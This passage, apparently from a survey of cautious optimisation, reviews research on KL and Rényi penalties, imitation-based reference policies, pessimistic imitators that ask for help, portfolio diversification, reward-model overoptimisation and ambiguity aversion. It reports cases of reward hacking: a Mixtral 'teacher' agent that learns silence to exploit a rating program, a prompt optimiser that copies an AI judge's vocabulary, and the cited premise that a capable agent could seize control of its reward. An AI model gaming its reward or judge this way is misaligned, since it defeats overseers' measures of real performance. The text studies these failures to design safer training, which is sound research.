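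Huang and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose choices the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Their proof assumes that rewards are bounded, which excludes heavy tails, and that people's comparisons follow a standard formula. It also assumes realizability, which here means that the policies the method can learn include the best one under the penalty. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the ideal β from data.

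Zhang and colleagues allow unbounded scores. They assume that the probability of a score differing from the reference policy's average by at least t is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)<sup>θ</sup>) for some scale K. When θ is below 1, the tails can be heavy enough to make a KL penalty ineffective. They prove that a limit on D<sub>α</sub> also limits the average score, and the higher orders did better than KL in their training runs with artificially heavy tails. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the *proxy* score, but true value could still fall.

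Their assumption also excludes tails that fall as a power of t. If F(t) falls as 1/t², the variance of the score is infinite, and an agent can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small χ² penalty by spreading its changes over many extreme levels. A Rényi penalty of order 3 would still work, because it needs only a finite average of |U|<sup>1.5</sup>. Heavier tails require higher orders. A cap on w, as in a quantilizer, works whenever the average of |U| is finite. Choosing the order requires knowing roughly how heavy the tail is, and the evidence for that comes from very rare events.

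### When the reference policy is an imitation

A strict penalty doesn't help if the reference policy itself allows bad behaviour. Designers often want an agent to stay close to what trusted people would do, but nobody can write that down exactly, so the agent instead stays close to a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can remove most of the protection.

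If an agent is close in KL divergence to an imitation, and the imitation is close to the policy it imitates, the agent can still be far from that policy. Suppose a plant operator never switches off the alarm, and an imitation of the operator switches it off once in a thousand choices. KL(operator‖imitation) is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitation perfectly has zero divergence from it, yet KL(agent‖operator) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the operator never does. Training an imitation on the operator's records reliably reduces only KL(operator‖imitation). An agent whose objective favours having the alarm off could then switch it off every time, with a KL(agent‖imitation) of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

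With more records, the imitator would learn to leave the alarm alone in familiar conditions. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with unfamiliar ones, where an imitator should be uncertain about what the operator would do. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the operator and gives each an initial weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the length of its program in bits, so simpler models start with more weight.

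The proof of their main theorem uses an event that has never happened, such as the plant's log reaching its millionth line, and pairs every model with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original model until the event, and afterwards predicts that the operator will do whatever produces a near-maximal proxy score. Its program is longer only by the B bits needed to describe the event, the proxy and the search for a high-scoring policy. Before the event, no observation can distinguish a twin from its original, so the twins together keep a share of at least about 2<sup>−B</sup> of the imitator's belief. When the event happens, the agent can adopt the twins' policy with a total KL divergence of at most about B bits, or 0.69B nats. If B is 100, that is 69 nats for the rest of the agent's existence. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent of 2020 became cautious because of a similar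 twin, but here the twins give the agent more freedom.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the KL budget that an agent needs for a near-maximal proxy score:

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(s) bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the proxy, E is the new event, and d is a small constant for the search procedure. The last term describes s, a number the search needs, equal to the target score multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a designer of such a policy could often adjust the target to make s simple, but this isn't guaranteed to be possible without lowering the target much. The theorem doesn't show that a high proxy score is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that separate premise with earlier arguments that a capable agent could maximise its reward by taking control of how people assign it.

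The limit doesn't depend on what the operator would do or on how long the agent acts after the event. Extra training data affects it only because simple events that have already happened can no longer be new. This helps very slowly, since Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t.

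Using a different measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. An agent allowed a distance of 0.1 could cause a disaster 10% of the time, even if its reference policy were the operator's own and never caused one. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from doing anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

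### The silent teacher

No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral model wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. Another program rated how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and these ratings were the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

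With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation contained several silences, the original model was more likely to produce further silences. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy but couldn't always keep it going.

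A second language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations in pairs. It rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 82.3% of comparisons.

A policy within 10 nats of the reference policy can always do something that the reference policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model imitates, although it was within 10 nats of the model. They relied on their judgment of what is plausible and didn't count silent teachers in the training data.

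In longer conversations, the same total budget meant fewer nats per token, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A small penalty per token can therefore be misleading if the agent needs to depart sharply from the reference policy only once. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use few nats to steer an imitation into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, since silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

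An imitation can also fail because its predicted uncertainty is too small. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at simulated movement tasks. Each network predicted an action and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation shrank towards zero away from the experts' demonstrations. The KL divergence between two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means 1 apart is 1/(2σ²), which is 50 nats when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore forces the agent to copy the imitation most closely in situations where the imitation had the least data to learn from.

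Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using an imitation policy whose standard deviation grows away from the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better. But the designers did want those agents to maximise their reward. If the reward is faulty, this kind of imitation policy has the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe, because its larger standard deviation in unfamiliar situations loosens the penalty there.

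### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that keeps several weighted models of the operator, for example two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the models assigns it.

| Action | First model | Second model | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
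| Close valve | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Switch off alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 the imitator asks the operator what to do. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the weighted average of the probabilities, and an agent could then switch off the alarm for certain with a KL divergence of ln 25, or about 3.2 nats, from that imitator. If the pessimistic imitator is the reference policy, no finite limit on the KL divergence would allow this, because that imitator gives switching off the alarm zero probability.

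If the true model of the operator is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operator does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the operator, so any KL budget limits the agent at least as strictly as it would if the operator were the reference policy. The imitator keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model and all more probable ones. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the true model's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below 10<sup>−8</sup>. The imitator may then keep many models, and the more they disagree, the more often it asks for help.

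An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the imitator's chance of asking tends to zero, because the sum of its cube over all time steps is finite. This still allows many questions. A chance of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the bound, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Someone has to be available to answer, and the agent has to be able to wait for the answer.

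Like Cohen and Hutter's guarantees, this one needs realizability, and it takes too much computation to consider enough models to make realizability likely. Nobody has yet found a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility. Even a perfect version would rule out improvements that the operator would never make.

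## Evidence from investment portfolios and trained AI systems

The guarantees for quantilizers, penalties and worst-case rules depend on assumptions that a designer often can't check. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving a restrained agent and an unrestrained one the same task and comparing their results. Economists have done this with decades of market returns, and AI researchers have done it with language models and simulated robots. The restrained agent did better in many of these comparisons, but several cautious methods did worse than no caution.

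### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and variance of her return should divide her money. She estimates each asset's expected return, its variance and its correlations with the other assets, then solves for the best mixture. Under a much simpler rule, known as 1/N, she estimates nothing and puts an equal share into each of N assets, restoring the equal shares from time to time.

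In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimising models against 1/N, which divides money equally among N assets, on seven sets of market data. They used each model to build portfolios from past returns, then compared the later results on three measures. The first was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The second was the guaranteed return that an investor would value as highly as the portfolio, and the third was the amount of trading. No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three.

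An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example of how optimising goes wrong. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the optimised portfolio puts 635% of her money into it and bets 535% against the other. She then expects a return of about 14%, but the true expected return is still 8%, and the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%.

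Longer records would reduce such errors, but only slowly. For parameters typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that basic optimisation needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors normally use five or ten years of data.

Several of the 14 models already included Bayesian corrections for estimation error. Without further limits, these models did much worse than both 1/N and the models that banned short selling (betting that an asset will fall). The model with the best Sharpe ratios banned short selling and ignored expected returns, though it wasn't significantly better than 1/N on any dataset. So a crude limit on action protected investors better than the statistical corrections. This is evidence against those particular corrections, but a Bayesian could still hope to find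 a better prior.

### Replies and retests

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results of optimised portfolios to their inputs. It argues that short, rolling samples produce implausible expected returns, and that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the estimates come from longer samples or even from naive assumptions.

A retest in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) partly supports them. It repeated the comparison on six datasets with returns up to 2023. Using ten years of data for each decision, the original strategies had significantly better Sharpe ratios than 1/N in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti think more volatile markets explain the increase. But an optimising strategy also did significantly worse than 1/N in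 19 of 72 cases by the same test, and no strategy won on every dataset.

Using all earlier data instead of only the last ten years raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of basic optimisation from 0.06 to 0.39 on a set of industry portfolios, where 1/N had 0.22. On a set of S&P 500 sectors, however, using all the data lowered the ratio from 0.14 to 0.12, and 1/N again had 0.22.

Researchers may also have chosen datasets that happened to favour their methods. Li took 13 rules that others had reported as beating 1/N and tried them on 6,000 datasets sampled from US stocks. Each rule beat 1/N significantly in at most 10% of the datasets, and most did worse overall. Longer records didn't change this conclusion.

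The case for optimisation is stronger when the investor has some forecasting ability or few assets to compare. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising. *Horses for Courses* (Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, 2020) recommends optimising the split between broad asset classes and using 1/N for individual stocks. This agrees with simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, in which optimisation did better with fewer assets because there was less to estimate.

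### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in AI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

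For best-of-N sampling, the change in the gold score closely followed the curve

αd − βd²,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward models. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), so moderate optimisation beat both extremes. In their reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. These results use another reward model to measure quality, so they show the effect of errors in the proxy relative to that model and not to people.

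Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers should penalise changes in how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on actions alone can miss large departures, because a driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual at every moment will soon be somewhere unusual, even though each action is nearly normal. Their penalty is the χ² divergence of these frequencies from the reference policy's. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in RLHF, it prevented more damage from faulty rewards than a KL penalty on actions. The researchers knew the true reward in these tests, but designers usually don't.

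### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try an overrated action and find out that it is bad, but an offline agent never gets this correction. Its errors can also spread, because it estimates an action's value partly from its estimates for the actions that would follow.

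Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to give low values to actions it would otherwise favour, unless the data support them. On simulated control tasks and video games, their agents often earned two to five times as much reward as agents trained with earlier offline methods. The advantage was greatest when the data came from a mixture of behaviours. Some of the earlier methods also kept the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so part of the gain came from changing the kind of restraint.

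### Choosing among sampled answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* adds a penalty to best-of-N based on the prediction error of a small network. The network is trained on ordinary answers to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for them. It predicts these features badly for unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is.

The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters and sampled up to 512 answers to each question. An answer counted as good only if it was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and at 512 samples.

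| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On school maths, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by almost ten points. On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty network was trained only on school maths, so these tasks were new to it too, but the reward model evidently made accuracy worse on BigBench-Hard when it had many answers to choose from.

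The gains depended on how the method measured unfamiliarity. When the network predicted the features of a random network rather than those of the reward model, accuracy on school maths at 512 samples never rose above 74.9%. Larger networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they predicted the features of unusual answers well too.

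Familiarity may have helped partly because ordinary answers usually followed the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The result may not carry over to tasks where the best answers look unusual.

### Searching harder with a robot

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study simulated robots that plan by searching. At each step, the planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates behaviour in the data, and generates 256 plans by varying what that policy would do next. A reward model, trained on comparisons made by people or by a program, scores each plan. The planner averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the averaged plan. Searching harder means concentrating the weight on the highest-scoring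 plans.

The calibrated rule uses 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, with the plans in each pair ranked by true return. It searches harder if the reward model ranks these pairs well, and doesn't search at all if the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is zero or negative. The table shows the average true return for each method.

| Task and training labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Calibrated rule | Hard search with the true reward |
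|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 357 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 539 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 840 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 852 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 959 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than gentle search on all five tasks, and worse than the cloned policy it started from. With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The calibrated rule avoided these failures, but it beat the cloned policy only on the hopping task. On the arm tasks, the cloned policy did better without any search.

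Restraint also reduces the gain from search when the reward model is good enough. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, and the calibrated rule achieved only part of that gain. A flawed reward model isn't the only reason hard search can fail. Hard search hurt the hopping robot's performance even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that came later.

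χ² weights, which make the highest-scoring plans less dominant, did little for hard search. They raised the return on the running task from 262 to 364 but lowered it on the hopping task from 356 to 303, and changed the other results only slightly. For a given distance from the original plans, χ² and KL weights gave similar returns, so χ² weights helped mainly by moving the planner less far.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on what a planner can guarantee. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidate plans, the true gain from a set of weights is at least

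estimated gain − σ√χ².

When the planner picks the best of 256 plans, √χ² is about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best is typically only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The guarantee therefore fails unless σ is less than about 18% of the standard deviation of the scores. The planner might still do well without the guarantee, since errors are rarely as bad as they could be.

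Better labels helped more than any of the restraints. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own attempts, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also subtracted the disagreement among five reward models from the average score, the return reached 975, above the cloned policy's 898. They ran all of these experiments in simulation, with small networks and usually ten runs for each result, and supplied the human labels themselves.

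### Worst cases that are too pessimistic

A worst-case rule can be so cautious that it performs worse than plain optimisation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a proxy reward model. A separate reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons, scored the results. The table gives the largest improvement each method reached during training.

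| Method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Plain training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Plain training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Average of several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 |
| Discouraging unfamiliar answers | 0.96 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

GRPO and PPO are standard training algorithms. The worst-case value method, a form of maxmin, came last. The winning method is also based on the worst case, but for *regret*, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

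Gans's three answers show how the two rules differ. The proxy scores C at 0.64, A at 0.62 and B at 0.48. Suppose the errors in these scores add up to at most 0.1. Minimising the worst-case regret gives C a probability of 60% and A 40%, while maximising the worst-case value gives each of them 50%. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the worst-case value rule if the proxy ranks the answers correctly. Here the proxy ranks C first although it is really the worst answer, so the regret rule averages a true value of 0.60 and the worst-case value rule averages 0.65.

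Wang and colleagues argue that keeping a model close to its starting point can limit the damage from a bad proxy, but that it also blocks useful improvements and doesn't fix the objective. Their method changes the reward instead. None of the methods they compared included a KL penalty in its training objective, so the experiment doesn't test whether their method works better than such a penalty. They also set the amount of uncertainty and tuned their method using a stronger reward model, which a designer may not have. All the methods could get worse if training continued too long, and each score in the table comes from the best moment in training, which someone without the separate judge couldn't identify.

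Penalising disagreement among reward models has had mixed results elsewhere. In Bakshi and Bose's running task, subtracting the disagreement among five models gave a return of 295, compared with 485 for χ² weights on the models' plain average. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the disagreement penalty did better, with 801 against 538. The two methods also weighted plans differently, so the penalty may not fully explain either difference.

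Similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among their five models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes shared an error. Ensembles worked better when their models had differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the final stage.

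### Training without a KL penalty

Some of the strongest evidence against penalising departure from the starting model comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on maths problems and rewarded it for reaching the known answer. They left out the KL penalty, reasoning that a model learning to work through long problems has to move far from where it started. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, compared with 47% for an earlier model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting point. They changed several other things too, so the score doesn't show how much dropping the penalty helped.

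Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tested the penalty more directly by training models with and without it, again on problems with checkable answers. They got the best results without it.

Training of this kind still limits how much the model can change in one step, because the algorithms clip each update. But nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so it can change a lot over many updates. Training works without that constraint because the reward is close to the real goal. A learned reward model may score a long, confident answer above a correct one, but style doesn't affect a program that compares the final number with the right one.

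The success may not extend to every automatic check. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a program's tests cover only some of what it should do, so a model can learn to pass the tests and neglect the rest. Even in maths, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

### Errors on the options that optimisation favours

Bakshi and Bose's reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 labels, ordered 88% of new comparisons correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true returns among the planner's candidates. The hopping model looked far worse on its training data, where its scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward at each step, yet its correlation on the planner's candidates was 0.66. The correlation on the planner's candidates predicted the first effect of searching to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings, while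 the usual accuracy tests did not predict it.

The human labels for the drawer show how high average accuracy can hide the important errors. The person couldn't decide on 55 of the 300 pairs, but the labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest, and the reward model trained on them had the best test accuracy of all. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true order for all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten attempts instead of none. The planner had to choose between very similar plans, and the human labels gave the least information about those.

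Whether mild optimisation is safe also depends on where the proxy's errors are. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the reference policy has an average true value of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare outputs, and as in Gans's example, weakening the KL penalty first raises the true value (to 0.67) and then lowers it (to 0.40). A second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of what the reference policy produces. Optimising against that proxy lowers the true value from the start, so a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to keep the agent at the reference policy. A more tightly restricted optimiser, which can change the outputs in only one way, does even worse and ends at 0.04. The numbers are invented and don't test real systems, but they show that staying close to familiar behaviour protects an agent only if the proxy is reasonably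 accurate there.

Limits on optimisation can also fail because they measure the wrong thing. Wahi describes an automatic process for improving the instructions given to a language model that looked for defects. One revision copied the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A limit on the length of edits might not have prevented this, since a short instruction can change every answer a model gives.

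A designer can check a proxy on the options the optimiser proposes, as Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule does, but the check has to be independent of the proxy. When the researcher whose labels trained the drawer model also ranked the 100 pairs of plans, the rule relied too heavily on the model, and the planner opened the drawer in only five of ten attempts. When the other researcher ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

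## What caution costs and how its level is set

Restraint protects the grower only while her familiar crop remains a good one. Suppose a new pest attacks only that crop, so that it loses 20 in any season. If her estimate of 0.9 is right, the bold crop is still worth 14 on average. A grower who trusts the familiar crop's long record then does 34 worse per season, on average, than a maximiser, who would plant the bold crop even without knowing about the pest.

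None of the methods for holding back would detect the pest. Her records do not include it, so a penalty on departing from past behaviour pushes her towards the damaged crop. A quantilizer limits expected harm only relative to the reference policy, which helps little if that policy itself now loses 20 a year. Staying close to past behaviour guards against selection-induced shift, but an external shift can worsen the options the agent has checked most thoroughly.

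If she does think of the pest, pessimism may favour the bold crop. When she considers every probability of a wet season from 0.8 to 0.95, the bold crop's worst-case value is 8 and the familiar crop's is 9.6. If she also allows a chance of up to 6% that the pest arrives, the familiar crop's worst-case value falls to about 7.8, and she plants the bold one.

A safe option and a familiar one can be different. Simeone describes a safe action as a default whose utility is guaranteed in every state compatible with what the agent has observed, which doesn't require anyone to have tried it before. Doing nothing isn't automatically safe either. If the grower leaves her field empty, no crop can fail, but she still owes the rent. An agent that declines to act and passes the decision to a person has still made a choice, and Simeone suggests either penalising it for abstaining or counting the result of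 what the person does.

### Choosing how cautious to be

Every method requires the agent to choose a number, such as θ, β, q or the size of a set of distributions. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out that the size of the set reflects both how little the agent knows and how much she dislikes not knowing. A grower who considers every value from 0.8 to 0.95 may have poor records or a strong dislike of uncertainty. Better records would justify shrinking her set only in the first case.

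Almost any regulariser is optimal for some worst-case problem, so she can't choose one by asking which is optimal. She has to decide which shifts to guard against, as the pest example shows, and then how large a shift to allow for.

In one approach, which Simeone describes, the agent picks a risk level α and uses data it has set aside to build a *prediction set*, which contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α. It then takes the action with the best worst case inside the set, and has a probability of at least 1 − α of doing at least as well as that worst case. If the grower picks α = 0.1, a set containing only "wet" is large enough, so she plants the bold crop for a 90% chance of 20. If she picks α = 0.05, the set must also include "dry", so she plants the familiar crop, which guarantees her 8.

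*Conformal prediction* builds such sets from past cases without knowing the distribution behind them. Its guarantee holds on average across cases, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the probability of a wet season has fallen to 0.7, a set containing only "wet" will be wrong about three times in ten. Set-aside data can therefore calibrate an agent's caution about errors that already appear in the data, but not about a later shift.

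Economists often ask instead whether the agent would have noticed the shift. Hansen, Sargent and Wang use this idea in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* to constrain the one parameter governing their agent's taste for robustness. Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend it in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* for judging how much robustness is plausible. Suppose the records came from either the agent's model or the adversary's worst case, and a statistician who knows this picks whichever fits better. The *detection error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the two cases. A value near one half means the two models can barely be told apart using the records, while a value near zero means the agent is worrying about a model that her records practically rule out.

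For a grower with 20 seasons of records who is considering the bold crop, the figures are:

| θ | Adversary's probability of a wet season | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 52 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.1% |

A θ of 20 now looks too cautious, because 20 seasons would almost certainly have exposed so large a shift. But her choice still depends on her cutoff. If she guards against shifts with a detection error probability of at least 10%, θ is about 41 and she plants the familiar crop. With a cutoff of 20%, θ is about 58 and she plants the bold one. Longer records justify less caution. With 100 seasons instead of 20, the detection error probability at θ = 52 drops from 16% to about 2%.

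The test helps in judging whether an explanation based on doubt is far-fetched. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* applies it to share prices and cites a 2009 finding by Barillas and colleagues that modest doubts about a model can replace a large aversion to risk. The test is much less useful for events that have left no trace in past data. Two models that differ only about whether a pest will arrive next year make the same predictions about every past season, so the detection error probability is one half, however implausible the pest is.

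The grower is left to rely on judgement. If the true probability of a wet season is 0.9, the familiar crop earns her 4.2 less a season than the alternative, and if it is 0.7, the familiar crop earns her 7.4 more. If these are the only two possibilities, the familiar crop earns more on average when she gives 0.7 a chance of more than about 36%. A Bayesian will point out that she is now using the kind of weights she said she didn't have. She could reply that she only needs to decide whether the chance is above or below 36%, which is easier than giving an exact figure.

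### Reversed plans and refused information

Rules that use a set of distributions can also make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who defends the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urns as rational must also defend behaviour that most economists would find absurd. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, illustrates this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent follows maxmin and considers every proportion possible.

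A winning bet pays 10. "Red or yellow" wins with a known probability of 2/3, so its expected value is 6.7. "Black or yellow" wins only a third of the time if there are no yellow balls, so its worst-case value is 3.3. So she plans to bet on "red or yellow".

Now someone draws a ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow before she bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she is choosing between black and red. She then updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule and finds that the probability of black is between 1/3 and 1, while that of red is between 0 and 2/3. She now prefers black under the maxmin rule. So if she accepts the information, her plan becomes "black or yellow", which she values at only 3.3 beforehand.

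If she foresees this, she will refuse the free information and would pay up to 3.3 to avoid hearing it. If she doesn't foresee it, she can end up with less than she could have had, whatever the colour of the ball. For example, she might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow", then switch to black when she learns that the ball isn't yellow. That leaves her with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when she could have had the same bet for nothing.

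Forcing herself to keep to her plan causes a different problem. Suppose yellow pays 10, whichever other colour she picks, but only if she first spends 3. Her best plan is to spend the 3 and pick red if she learns the ball isn't yellow. If the price were 4, she would keep her money and pick black. In both cases she later faces the same choice between black and red, with the same information, yet her pick depends on whether she has already spent the money.

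Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who prefer known odds in urn experiments are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, people have reason to be suspicious because someone who offers a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, but nobody can manipulate the urn in the experiment.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these patterns are the price of a trade-off. An agent can't combine all of the following:

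- unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity;
- choices that ignore past costs and outcomes that can no longer happen;
- a guarantee that she will carry out her original plan.

Siniscalchi gives up the guarantee and has the agent plan around her own future choices. She refuses to hear about the yellow ball because she could then no longer commit to red, not because she dislikes information. If she could commit to a plan, free information would never make her worse off, since she could plan to ignore it.

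A modified example separates the two effects. Without information, the agent can bet only on "black or yellow", worth 3.3, or on red alone, worth 0. With information, she can choose again after learning whether the ball is yellow, so "red or yellow" also becomes possible. If she could commit to that bet, the information would be worth 3.3 to her. But she knows she would switch to black, so she expects to end up with "black or yellow", and the information is worth nothing to her.

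Siniscalchi adds that nobody has to feel embarrassed by such choices, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing a taste for consistent plans. That seems fair as a point about rationality, but the designer of a decision rule still has a practical reason to avoid one whose user would pay to avoid information.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the conflict by restricting the set of distributions. They call a set *rectangular* if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with other members' probabilities for what follows. An agent who has such a set and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule will keep to her plans.

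For the urn, this means adding many distributions. The probability that the ball isn't yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability that it is black, if it isn't yellow, also ranges from 1/3 to 1. If these can be combined freely, the probability of black can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, "red or yellow" has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent plans on "black or yellow" from the start and has no reason to refuse the information. Her choices are now consistent, but only because she ignores the one thing she knew for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are black.

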